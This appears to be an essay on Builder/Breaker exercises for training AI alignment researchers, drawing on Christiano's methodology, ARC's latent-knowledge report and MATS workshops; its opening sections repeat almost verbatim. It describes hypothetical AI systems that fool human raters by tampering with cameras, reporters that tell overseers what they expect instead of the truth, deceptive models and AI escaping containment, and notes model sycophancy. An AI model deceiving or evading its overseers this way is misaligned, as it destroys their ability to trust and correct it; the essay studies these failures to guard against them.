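# Propose-and-break exercises for training junior alignment theorists

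## What the exercise is and why alignment theorists use it

A propose-and-break exercise is a way to practise research on the safety of advanced AI. One person writes a plan for making an AI system safe. That person or someone else then looks for a way the plan could still end in disaster. The author repairs the plan, and the search for failures starts again.

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher who has run the exercise as a workshop, illustrates it with a plan to build an "oracle" AI that only makes predictions, instead of an agent that acts in the world. An oracle would be worth a lot of money, and because it has no agency, it would have no reason to act against people. But if a less careful competitor builds an agent six months after the first lab builds its oracle, nothing in the plan would stop that agent from causing a catastrophe. Langosco's repair is to train the oracle to answer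 questions such as whether a given research programme will have catastrophic consequences, and whether talking to a particular person would help to stop that programme. The oracle can then warn its owners when a rival comes close to deploying something dangerous, and tell them how to talk the rival out of it.

The objection is compatible with everything the plan assumes about the oracle, including that it is harmless, because the disaster comes from elsewhere. The repaired plan can also be attacked. The rival might not listen, and a system that works out which words will move people may be doing more than predicting. Langosco was not quite happy with the example, because the flaw is so obvious that nobody has to work through the details, and the exercise normally involves more of that work.

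The Builder puts forward a plan and repairs it, while the Breaker looks for ways it could fail. The proposal consists of the plan and its assumptions. A break is a concrete story, consistent with those assumptions, in which the proposal ends badly. A patch is a change meant to remove a break.

### The ideas behind the game

Paul Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, defines AI alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". Most of the difficulty is in making them do so robustly. Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, step by step, until the model does well on some score, usually a "loss", where lower is better. Often no formula captures what people want, so developers get the score from human raters who judge the model's outputs. This is called training on human feedback,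 and it pushes the model towards outputs that raters like.

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) works through a simple case in which a model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would earn a high rating. If the model comes to understand the world better than the raters do, there may be plans that gather influence in ways no rater would notice and use it to feed the cameras false footage. That footage can look better than anything that could really happen, and the raters can judge only what they see, so the search would pick such a plan. Christiano thought this pretty likely eventually, though far from certain.

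A model can behave well in training for the wrong reasons. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a model may do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. For example, suppose two models answer questions about what is happening in a room shown on video. One reports what it has worked out about the room, and the other reports what a human watching the video would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) points out that both models give the same answers and get the same score as long as the humans who wrote the training answers were right. The developer can't tell from the score which one training has produced. The two models differ only where the human viewer would be wrong, which is where the developer most needs the truth.

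Experimental alignment researchers study problems like this by training and testing existing models. Theorists reason on paper about training methods, often for systems more capable than any available, and try to work out what could go wrong before anyone builds them. Many people do both, and theorists don't necessarily think theory is the larger part of the work. Christiano expected applied work to exceed theoretical work by orders of magnitude even if somebody found a really good algorithm on paper, and he gave roughly even odds that there would be no big theoretical insight. He started on paper because it was faster, since thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice.

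### The missing feedback

A chemistry student who misjudges a reaction may find out the same afternoon. Over time, mostly by being wrong, she learns which methods tend to work and how far to trust a surprising result. Langosco's case for the exercise starts from this observation. People who study AI systems that do not exist yet get few results that contradict them, so they can pursue a bad research direction for years without being forced to drop it. Experiments on current models supply some correction, but alignment researchers disagree on how much these experiments show about much more capable successors.

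Langosco describes the exercise as the best approximation he knows to the missing feedback loop. The trainee commits to a proposal she believes in, somebody shows her where it fails, and her surprise partly substitutes for a failed experiment.

The exercise can only partly replace experiments. An experiment can contradict a belief that everyone in the room holds, but if Builder and Breaker share a false belief about how trained models behave, they can play twenty rounds without ever questioning it. The Breaker's account of how a proposal fails may also be convincing but wrong, and a trainee who gives up a sound proposal because of it has learned something false.

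An objection can expose a conflict among the Builder's existing beliefs. The Builder of the oracle plan presumably knew that AI labs have competitors but had not connected that fact with the plan. Making the connection required no experiment. Langosco adds that both steps have to be done in earnest. I think most of the exercise's value, in the sense of justified belief, depends on this condition.

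## What the exercise is and why alignment theorists use it

A propose-and-break exercise is a way of practising research on the safety of advanced AI. One person writes a plan for making an AI system safe, and then that person or someone else looks for a way the plan could still end in disaster. The author then repairs the plan, and the search starts again.

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher who has run the exercise as a workshop, illustrates it with an "oracle" AI. The plan is to build a system that only makes predictions, instead of an agent that acts in the world. An oracle would be worth a lot of money, and because it has no agency, it would have no reason to act against people. But suppose one lab builds its oracle, and six months later a less careful competitor builds an agent. Nothing in the plan would stop that agent from causing the catastrophe. Langosco's repair is to train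 the oracle to answer questions such as whether a given research programme will have catastrophic consequences, and whether talking to a particular person would help to stop that programme. The oracle can then warn its owners when a rival comes close to deploying something dangerous, and tell them how to talk the rival out of it.

The objection is compatible with everything the plan assumes about the oracle, including its harmlessness, because the disaster comes from elsewhere. The repaired plan is also open to attack. The rival might not listen, and a system that works out which words will move people may no longer be merely predicting. Langosco was not quite happy with the example because the flaw is so obvious that nobody has to work through the details, and the exercise normally involves more of that work.

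The Builder puts forward a plan and repairs it, and the Breaker looks for its failures. The proposal is the plan together with its assumptions. A break is a concrete story, consistent with those assumptions, in which the proposal ends badly, and a patch is a change that should remove a break.

### The ideas behind the game

Paul Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, defines AI alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". Most of the difficulty is in doing this robustly. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, step by step, until the model does well on some score (usually the "loss", where lower is better). Often no formula captures what people want, so developers get the score from raters who judge the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that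 the raters like. This is called training on human feedback.

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) works through a simple case in which a model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos based only on what they can see, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would earn a high rating. If the model comes to understand the world better than the raters do, there may be plans that gain influence in ways no rater would notice and use it to make the cameras show false scenes. These scenes can look better than anything that could really happen, so the search would pick such a plan. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain.

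Good behaviour in training does not rule such things out, because a model can behave well there for the wrong reasons. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a model may do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. Suppose two models answer questions about what is happening in a room shown on video. One reports what it has worked out about the room, and the other reports what a human watching the video would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) points out that both models give the same answers and get the same score as long as the humans who wrote the training answers were right. The developer therefore can't tell from the score which model training has produced. The two differ only where the human viewer would be wrong, and those are the cases in which the developer most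 needs the truth.

Experimental alignment researchers study problems like this by training and testing existing models. Theorists reason on paper about training methods, often for systems more capable than any available, and try to work out what could go wrong before anyone builds them. They don't have to believe that theory is most of the work. Christiano expected applied work to exceed theoretical work by orders of magnitude even if somebody found a really good algorithm on paper, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. He started on paper because it was faster, since thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice.

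### The missing feedback

Langosco's case for the exercise starts from how researchers learn by being wrong. A chemistry student who misjudges a reaction may find out the same afternoon. Over time she learns, largely from such mistakes, which methods tend to work and how far to trust a surprising result. People who study AI systems that do not exist yet get few results that contradict them, so they can stick with a bad research direction for years. Experiments on current models provide some correction, but alignment researchers disagree about how much those experiments show about far more capable successors.

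Langosco says the exercise is the best approximation he knows to the missing feedback. The trainee commits to a proposal she believes in, somebody shows her where it fails, and her surprise partly replaces the feedback she would have gotten from a failed experiment.

The exercise can only partly replace experiments, because a critic's objection is not an observation. An experiment can show that everyone in the room is wrong. If Builder and Breaker share a false belief about how trained models behave, they can play twenty rounds without questioning it, since every objection comes from one of them. The Breaker may also be wrong. A story of failure can be convincing without being true, and a trainee who gives up a sound proposal because of one has learned something false.

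An objection can expose a conflict among things the Builder already believes. Anyone proposing the oracle plan presumably knows that AI labs have competitors but hasn't connected that fact with the plan, and making the connection takes no experiment. Langosco adds that both steps have to be done in earnest, because people have good grounds for pessimism about AI risk only after really trying to find solutions, and for optimism about a proposal only after really trying to break it.

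John Wentworth, the best-known trainer to use the exercise, did not treat it as a replacement for evidence either. His *MATS Models* (2022) describes how he trained newcomers in MATS, a fellowship programme for future alignment researchers. He argues that the space of possible theories is exponentially large and only a tiny fraction of them are true or useful, so a theorist needs a lot of information to narrow them down. The physical world is the most readily available source. He therefore put a theorist and an experimentalist on every team, and in a companion exercise his trainees took claims from their own game and asked what everyday experience already showed about them.

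### From research method to training exercise

The exercise began as a working habit of Christiano's, who in 2021 described his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The failure he cared about was an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He ruled out an algorithm if he could think of a story in which it led to that failure or could not compete with less safe alternatives. The story did not have to be likely, but it could not contradict anything he knew about the world.

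In his own examples, each break leads to the next proposal. The camera story rules out plain human feedback, so the next idea is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. He then described a model that has learned about events off camera, but through a process too complex to split into pieces that an assistant could check. The next idea is to search only among models of the world that a human can understand. To break this, he imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, so that a human could use its model to predict the video without learning any of the facts people care about. He found that this break fails, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. A weaker version survived, in which the AI's concepts are only lower-level than human ones, or alien, and he went back to improving the algorithm.

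Alternating between proposals and failure stories can end well in two ways. One is finding an algorithm that is precise enough to implement and for which nobody can tell a failure story. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that looks that good at 25–50%. The other is finding a set of failure stories that he can unify into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which he hoped would at least show what the fundamental difficulties are.

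In a December 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) presented the method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker" and applied it to a single problem, getting a model to report what it knows. The report showed outsiders the method, and a contest let them try the builder's side. ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid eight of them a total of $70,000. One entrant, who was new to AI safety at the time, later wrote in a review under ARC's announcement that most of the report's value for them had come from seeing the method in action.

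Wentworth brought the same back-and-forth into a classroom in the summer of 2022. About fifteen MATS participants wrote a shared "game tree", a nested record of strategies, failures and patches. He wanted to spare them the years he thinks most newcomers waste on dead ends and low-value problems. The vocabularies soon mixed. In *Alignment Game Tree*, a surviving document from a session of this kind, the players label their objections "BREAKER".

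In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (September 2022), the theorist Abram Demski interprets the game more generally, remarking that it is to an extent just the ordinary method of philosophy. He thinks of it as cooperative, with both players mapping the same space of proposals while the Breaker guards against accepting a plan that fails and the Builder against discarding one that would work. As an exercise, he asks readers to play the game with the goal of avoiding AI catastrophe and, once they have a vague but plausible plan in English, to find the terms they would have to define more rigorously before anyone could judge it.

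Langosco's version followed in June 2023. He took the names of the roles from ARC's report, but he noticed Demski's essay only after writing his own, and other people then pointed him to Wentworth's exercise. Several people who wanted to train judgment about alignment thus arrived at nearly the same routine without each learning it from the last, which is some evidence of its appeal but little evidence that it works.

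The most recent and most insistent recommendation comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025). He tells newcomers to play the game perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and ranks this among the few most important pieces of advice in a long list. He acknowledges that he offers no evidence for the list, and gives as his credentials about a decade of work on the problem and some mentoring, with "unknown success".

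The exercise has a different goal in training than in research. A researcher wants a proposal that survives, or a good argument that none can, so a mistaken break could mean losing a solution. A trainee is learning to judge proposals better, so the exercise can succeed even if her own proposal is worthless. Langosco accordingly congratulates players whose proposals turn out to be unfixable and tells them to start again with a new idea. This makes sense in a classroom because a failed proposal can teach a good deal, but it also means that trainees can complete round after round successfully without ever seeing a proposal that survives. And even if the method works well for Christiano, it may not work for a beginner, who has much less to go on when deciding whether a failure story is plausible.

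### What is in dispute

Advocates expect that after enough rounds the same failures will turn up under very different proposals. Such a recurring difficulty may be a sign of a core difficulty, a problem that any successful proposal would have to solve, or it may only reflect what this group of players finds easy to say. Wentworth takes the first view. He points out that he, Christiano and another theorist, Scott Garrabrant, took very different paths to essentially the same problem, how to match an AI's picture of the world to a human's, and that Christiano got there within months of adopting his method. This is some evidence for Wentworth's view, but three theorists in a small field are hardly independent, and the judgment that Christiano's earlier approaches were dead ends is Wentworth's own.

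Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued against the game in the comments on Demski's essay. He thought it encourages players to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the solution space and have lost touch with the real problem. Demski replied that the Builder can answer a break with an argument or test the assumption it rests on, and that the fault might lie in how people play. Turner agreed that he was criticizing the practice as he remembered it, not the ideal game. His criticism still matters for training, since trainees learn the game as people actually play it.

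The worry is reflexive pessimism, the habit of judging proposals doomed whether or not the objection at hand shows that they are. This habit is hard to spot when most proposals are bad, because a trainee who understands the core difficulties and one who has only learned to say no will give nearly the same verdicts, much as the two models in the camera example get the same score. Telling the trainees apart requires a proposal that deserves to survive or an objection that does not hold.

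## Choosing the problem, the standard of proof and the players

Before the exercise starts, the facilitator chooses the problem and the standard for what counts as a failure. These choices affect each other and partly determine whether any proposal can survive. A proposal for a narrow technical task might withstand every failure the Breaker can imagine, but a plan that relies on governments or rival companies never will, because the Breaker can always imagine them behaving badly.

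### A whole plan or one component

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tells beginners to play mainly with full proposals for safe and useful AI, although he thinks the game also works for components, such as a decision theory (a rule for choosing among actions) that reliably keeps an AI short-sighted. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he warns that people who skip full proposals "won't learn about shell games". He doesn't explain the phrase there, but a shell game is a street swindle in which the operator moves a pea between cups so that it is never under the one the victim picks. The difficulty in an alignment plan can move around in the same way.

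Suppose a facilitator asks a trainee how to screen an AI's plans for danger, and she proposes a second AI that has learned to recognise dangerous plans. Her answer looks fine only because making the second AI trustworthy is another trainee's component, and that trainee may be assuming that a reliable screening system exists. If either of them had written out the whole plan, she would have had to explain why anyone should trust the second AI, and a Breaker could have attacked her explanation.

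Abram Demski worries more about wasted work. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he notes that the field has a list of recognised sub-problems, such as getting an AI to learn human values and stopping it from gaming its reward, but no specific plan that fits the parts together. Someone who picks one can't be very confident that solving it will help. Demski concedes that this wouldn't matter if researchers could state the sub-problems carefully enough, but they are still confused about many of the key concepts. He thinks they should therefore keep the statements informal for now and work out each part with the overall plan in mind. He recommends playing the game on the whole problem at least for a little while before settling on a part.

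Christiano and colleagues used the game on a single sub-problem, getting a model to report its latent knowledge. Such a narrow problem gets players to technical detail almost immediately, because the Builder has to describe a training strategy and the Breaker has to construct a case in which it works poorly. Players working on a whole plan can easily spend the hour debating whether a rival company would listen to warnings.

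The disagreement with Demski is smaller than it looks. ARC presented the problem as part of a plan for solving alignment, and its researchers chose it because they thought it was central. A beginner who gets the same problem from a facilitator hasn't done the thinking that led to that choice.

An exercise can narrow the task without giving up the whole problem. In Langosco's *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk*, players propose a complete story of how humanity avoids disaster, which may include governance as well as technical methods. If that is too much, they can choose one concrete disaster to prevent, such as a roughly human-level AI breaking out of containment.

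A commenter on Langosco's exercise describes a much narrower game from Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. The attacker describes a way a trained AI would depart from the wanted behaviour after deployment. The defender replies that some situation in training would have corrected an AI that made this mistake. The attacker then looks for a subtler departure, or for something else the AI could have learned that would lead to the same departure. The attacker wins if the defender has to rely on exotic and unlikely training data. The defender wins if the attacker has to claim that the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the departures come so late that people could already have used the AI to end the danger from other AI projects. Langosco's exercise has no comparable winning condition for the Builder.

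A narrow task isn't necessarily easier. John Wentworth asked a later MATS group to imagine a computer that finishes any program within microseconds, and to write a program for it that does one difficult job safely, such as working out what a user means by an English instruction and then doing it. He advised them to pick a job that seemed moderately confusing. One participant, who wrote *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, couldn't think of how to start any of the programs, so they never reached the obstacles the exercise should have exposed.

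It seems best for newcomers to start with whole plans and take the components from them. If several of their plans fail because nobody can find out what an AI knows, they have found ARC's sub-problem themselves and can say why it might matter. Benson-Tilsen suggests breaking five proposals, doing other things for a while, and then perhaps writing one or two new proposals and breaking them along with some from the literature.

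### How unlikely a failure can be

Before play starts, the Builder should write down exactly what the proposal will guarantee. Demski points out that the game works for both worst-case and probabilistic reasoning, depending on the conclusion the Builder argues for. If the Builder claims that a training method can't produce a deceptive model, any consistent story in which it does counts as a break, however improbable. If the Builder claims that the chance is below one in a thousand, the Breaker needs a story, or a group of related stories, that is more likely than that.

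Christiano preferred the worst-case standard partly for its speed. *My research methodology* gives two further reasons. A method that has to work in every case also has to work in very simple or extreme ones, so theorists can spend much of their time on toy examples that are easy to reason about. And nobody knows what advanced AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive, so a method that survives a very wide range of imagined failures is more likely to work in practice.

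He allows quite strange failure stories, but rejects any in which the AI is too weak to be worth worrying about. If a story contradicts an assumption about reality that he is willing to rely on, he wants to state the assumption precisely and explain why it justifies disregarding the failure. So even players using a worst-case standard need an agreed list of assumptions they won't question, and a facilitator can prevent a lot of argument by having them write it first.

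Demski uses coin flips to show how a probabilistic standard changes the game. The Builder's argument needs at least one flip to come up heads, and the Breaker objects that they could all come up tails. This counts as a break under the worst-case standard, however many coins there are, but under the probabilistic standard the players have to work out how likely it is. For ten fair coins the chance is 1 in 1,024, which Demski thinks may be too high when the stakes are catastrophic. For a billion coins the chance starts with about 300 million zeros after the decimal point, so the Builder can ignore it.

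This calculation assumes that the flips are independent. If there is a 1% chance that somebody has swapped all the coins for two-tailed ones, the chance of getting only tails is at least 1%, whether there are ten coins or a billion. A Breaker should therefore look for a common cause before arguing about individual coins. The same applies to a plan with many safeguards if a single flaw could disable all of them.

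The arithmetic is also hard on plans that have no obvious weak point. Demski wants Builders to make as few assumptions as possible and each one as plausible as possible. If a plan needs five independent assumptions, and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. To get the whole plan up to 90%, the Builder would need about 98% confidence in each assumption. (If the assumptions aren't independent, the answer lies between 50% and 90%, and it is highest when they all fail together.)

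Redundant arguments make the case for a plan's safety more robust. Demski tentatively defines a plan's "safety margin" as the number of assumptions that can fail without ruining the argument for safety. In his example, three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions. If any one assumption fails, one argument still stands, so the margin is one. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that at least one argument survives is about 97%, compared with 81% for a single argument that needs two assumptions. Demski warns that a Builder can also raise the margin by counting bad arguments.

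A Builder can be wrong to dismiss a particular failure even if it is improbable. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, imagines a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't think this is very likely, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If a hundred independent scenarios each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%. Demski makes a similar point about improbable counterexamples that suggest many others of the same kind.

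Shlegeris's main complaint is that people confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. The distinction matters when a Builder calls a Breaker's story far-fetched. Suppose ten smart people are checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. Even if only one action in a million is harmful and able to get past them, its rarity doesn't protect anyone, because the AI is looking for it. Now suppose the Breaker's story is instead that training will produce an unaligned AI. Training isn't a search for unaligned models, so it matters how rare they are. If half the models it might find were aligned, there would be an even chance of getting an aligned one. Shlegeris wrote the essay after noticing that he had been making this kind of mistake himself.

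Some reasons for assuming the worst apply even to people who don't expect it. Cryptographers design systems as if an eavesdropper reads every message, because a system that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Researchers may also want to work where they can make the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances. On this curve, a little progress changes the probability of catastrophe, p, in proportion to p(1 − p), so it helps about 25 times as much when p is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore prepare for a worse world than she expects. By the same argument, a pessimist should work on better worlds than she expects, which is a reason against worst-case play.

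Mary Phuong, who commented on Shlegeris's draft, proposes separating when to believe that things will go badly from when to focus on the worlds in which they do. Trainees need this distinction because worst-case objections sound like predictions. Demski's example is the idea that an AI trained by reward will take control of the reward signal. A reader of alignment research could easily think that researchers are confident of this, but the Breaker claims only that rewards can't rule it out. If a Builder relied on the AI taking control of the signal, the Breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

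Worst-case play trains people to find holes in an argument and to come up with strange but consistent cases. It requires no numbers, so a beginner can start straight away, but it won't help her choose between two flawed plans. Probabilistic play teaches her to make that choice and shows which assumption most deserves an experiment. But a beginner's probabilities are mostly guesses, and a Builder who likes her plan will tend to guess in its favour.

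As a compromise, a commenter on Langosco's exercise suggests asking how an actual human would break or escape from the scheme. This keeps the Breaker from inventing vague or magical powers. If no human could do it, the Breaker can imagine one who thinks ten times as fast, makes ten copies of herself and writes code with superhuman accuracy.

The worst-case standard suits components best, because the Builder has some hope of meeting it for a single component. Judging a whole plan requires probabilities, or at least rough agreement about which failures are too unlikely to matter. ARC now combines the two approaches. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator has to be robust to adversaries, so the worst-case standard now applies to it.

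### Who plays the Breaker

One person can play both roles, as Christiano did. Langosco's exercise also works alone. He asks players to judge a proposal only by their own understanding of it, and to set aside for now any thought that cleverer people have studied the question for longer and disagree. But a Builder who is also the Breaker has reasons to go easy on her own proposal. Benson-Tilsen tells researchers to notice when they are secretly hoping that an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding. Langosco calls discussion with others an important part of the exercise, so he finds a workshop convenient.

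Wentworth prefers a group of peers. He thinks these exercises generally go best without anyone whose judgment the players would hesitate to question. He gave his own trainees very little feedback on the content of their ideas because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him. He wants trainees to eventually look for holes in their own plans without being told to.

He said this in reply to a reader who had pictured a quite different exercise, in which a newcomer offers one idea after another and an experienced researcher explains why each won't work. The reader worried that one of those explanations might be wrong, and that a newcomer used to hearing such dismissals would never find out. The reader thought a dismissal was easier to question on paper than when it came from a mentor in the room. Working with peers reduces this problem, but peers are more likely to miss a flaw that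 an experienced researcher would see at once.

Wentworth made one exception in the summer of 2022, when his trainees spent two days practising building a "shoulder John", a mental model of Wentworth good enough to predict his objections. He gave them intensive feedback to help. They spent a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and one of its best-known pessimists. Wentworth chose the image of an adviser on the shoulder so that trainees would keep his views and Yudkowsky's separate from their own. A trainee with such a model can anticipate an experienced Breaker's objections at any time and still disagree with them.

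Another commenter thought this separation was possibly the most important part of the exercise and doubted that people usually manage it. The commenter's impression was that too many researchers had trained a "shoulder Eliezer" that pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts, and that this had probably harmed alignment research on average.

Wentworth replied that several times, when he disagreed with a participant, the participant said their model of him had predicted it. So the participant could predict his objection and still hold a different view. Wentworth admitted that this wasn't quite direct evidence that trainees had kept their own concepts. Someone can reject all of Yudkowsky's conclusions while still using his concepts to think about the subject, which was the commenter's worry. The evidence also relies on the mentor's own memory of these conversations. In any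 case, Wentworth thought the exercise took too many resources for most groups to copy.

Benson-Tilsen's solution is for mentors to give firm advice but keep it as abstract as possible, at least with very motivated trainees. He compares this to a climbing coach who tells a climber to try more varied methods instead of telling her where to put her foot. He also advises mentors against telling trainees to defer to a particular person on a key question, because that teaches them to defer to somebody. Trainees should assume that they are already deferring on many important questions and gradually find out where. They can also take this questioning too far. Benson-Tilsen has seen people ask what alignment even means as an easy way to look independent while avoiding what someone in the field is trying to teach them.

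A mentor can also help by acting as a facilitator. In the three-person teams of *MATS Models*, one member asks for examples, restates the theorist's idea and checks that the restatement is right. The facilitator doesn't suggest solutions or failure modes, because this could accidentally replace the theorist's vague idea with someone else's. Wentworth found that almost nobody was annoying enough in asking for concrete examples. He was describing other workshops, but a mentor could take this role while two trainees play Builder and Breaker.

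A language model is the cheapest Breaker, and a trainee has little reason to be embarrassed in front of it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, wrote in 2025 that leading models seemed to him decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and that they had helped him think through conceptual questions. This is one user's impression of models that developers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about how often a model's objection to an alignment proposal is correct.

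Carlsmith also explains why this is hard to measure. People can only judge conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it, and they don't get to see the answer afterwards. Alignment researchers disagree even about which existing work is good. Anyone scoring a model as a Breaker would first have to find proposals whose flaws the experts agree on.

Carlsmith also warns that models can be sycophantic, giving people answers that fit their biases. In this exercise, a trainee who asks for a flaw may get one even if the proposal is sound, and the model may give way when she argues back, however weak her reply. People usually have some evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and he thinks such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. A facilitator can make a rough check by giving the model two versions of a proposal, one with a known flaw and one with that flaw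 repaired, and seeing whether it makes the same objection to both. It also seems wise to let trainees look for breaks themselves before they consult the model, since that is the skill they came to practise.

### Time, group size and reading

Wentworth's general rule is that three people can actively work together on the same thing. A team of four usually does no better, and a team of five usually does worse because it starts to split into subgroups. But when he first ran the game tree at MATS, about fifteen people wrote in one document. He found it delightfully chaotic, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable, and he thought dedicated critics and better organisation would have helped. In the later programme, in late 2022, trainees played in groups of two or three. One person listed as many proposals as possible, the others tried to break them, and the group aimed for breadth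 over depth.

Those workshops usually lasted about an hour, sometimes up to two. Wentworth later agreed that many exercises in the programme had probably needed more time. An hour is enough to attack several proposals once each, but hardly enough to follow one through repeated patches. A facilitator who wants both should plan two sessions.

The trainees in late 2022 played their first game in the first week, with no set reading. The participant who described it found that playing quickly required knowing alignment proposals and their strengths and weaknesses from memory, and suggested consulting published descriptions during the game. Before the second game, in week five, Wentworth asked everyone to look at Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, a catalogue of reasons to expect alignment to fail, and at his own criticisms of popular approaches. He asked them to choose whatever most directly challenged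 their favorite strategies.

Known objections save time by letting trainees start from failures that others took years to find, but they can also skew the results. In the second game, Wentworth's trainees had to identify the failures that kept appearing under different proposals. If trainees have just read Yudkowsky's list, some failures may recur because the list is fresh in their minds, which makes the pattern weaker evidence of a core difficulty. Demski suggests that readers who want to avoid the influence of other people's ideas try the exercise before reading the plans he discusses.

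Benson-Tilsen recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and little else, arguing that the field hasn't solved its problems and nobody can get the understanding they need from reading. Langosco offers a longer, optional list for inspiration at any point. It is probably best to let trainees read proposals before their first attempt and objections only after it. This gives them something to work on, and the group can later compare its first tree with its second to see which failures it found without help.

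The published versions combine these choices as follows.

| Version | Problem | Standard | Players | Time and reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My research methodology*, 2021 | Preventing AI that deceives people and resists correction | Worst case | One person in both roles | Open-ended research |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2021 | Getting a model to report what it knows | Worst case | Builder and Breaker in a written dialogue | Open-ended research |
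| *MATS Models*, summer 2022 | Whole strategies | Evidence for and against each assumption | About 15 people in one document | Part of a three-week training period |
| *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, 2022 | The whole problem, then a part | Either, depending on the Builder's conclusion | Two cooperating roles | First attempt before reading Demski's examples |
| *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, late 2022 | As many proposals as possible | None specified | Groups of two or three | Usually about an hour; known objections before the second game |
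| *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk*, 2023 | Whole plans, including governance | The player's own view of what is feasible | One person or a workshop, with outside discussion | No fixed time; optional reading |
| *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, 2025 | Mainly whole proposals at first | Fundamental reasons why an idea cannot work | The researcher, with abstract advice from any mentor | Five proposals, then other work; little reading |

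## One round of proposing, breaking and patching

Christiano and colleagues' report on latent knowledge is probably the best place to see whole rounds of the exercise, because it records their failed proposals and the arguments that refuted them. It illustrates the problem with a story about a diamond.

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building with so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't work out how to use them against a clever thief. An AI operates them instead. The AI's main part, the predictor, uses the camera's recent footage to predict the video the camera would record next if the AI took a given sequence of actions. As in Christiano's camera example, the AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

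Some of those actions may leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or make the camera show a false picture. The predicted video looks fine, so people approve it. But the predictor could hardly have got that video right without taking the swap or the tampering into account, and in this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. More cameras might help, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too. The authors would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room than have owners keep adding sensors to protect it from their own security system.

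To do this they attach a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in plain language. People can't supply correct answers about thefts they can't detect, so the first proposal is to train the reporter only on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people can label every case with confidence. The Builder hopes that the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things that no human can follow. This is reasonable because the predictor's calculations already contain the information about what is going on, and putting that information into words may be the most natural way to answer a question.

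### The human simulator

To break this proposal, the Breaker has to describe a case in which the training produces a bad reporter, which requires saying how the predictor works inside. The authors assume that it uses a Bayes net, a diagram with arrows running from each variable to the ones that depend on it. The net gives the probability of every value of a variable for each combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Given the actions and the video so far, one can in principle calculate how likely everything else is.

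"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that people also think with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. A person might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A good reporter, called the direct translator, would search the predictor's points for the diamond and answer with the matching value of the person's variable.

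The Breaker describes a different reporter, the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the predicted video, runs them through a copy of the human's net, and reports what a person watching would conclude. As with the two models that answered questions about a filmed room, correct labels give both reporters the same score, so training may find either. If people make even one labeling mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. The paper rules out this advantage by granting the Builder perfect labels, and the break still works.

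An obvious objection is that real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. The authors agree, but their worst-case standard only requires a case to be possible. They also think a realistic predictor would probably do something like this some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks and fail on a tidy one. These last two arguments should matter more to players who use a probabilistic standard.

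The authors break the round down into five moves:

1. The Builder proposes a way to train the reporter. (Use questions that people can answer with confidence.)
2. The Breaker describes a test case. (The predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.)
3. The Builder says what the reporter should learn in that case. (Direct translation.)
4. The Breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. (The human simulator.)
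5. The Builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, either by asking for details until an inconsistency appears or by showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the Builder wins the argument, the Breaker needs a new test case. If the Breaker wins, the Builder needs a new proposal. However, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" often lets the Builder revise the description of the good reporter first, sometimes with ideas from the bad one.

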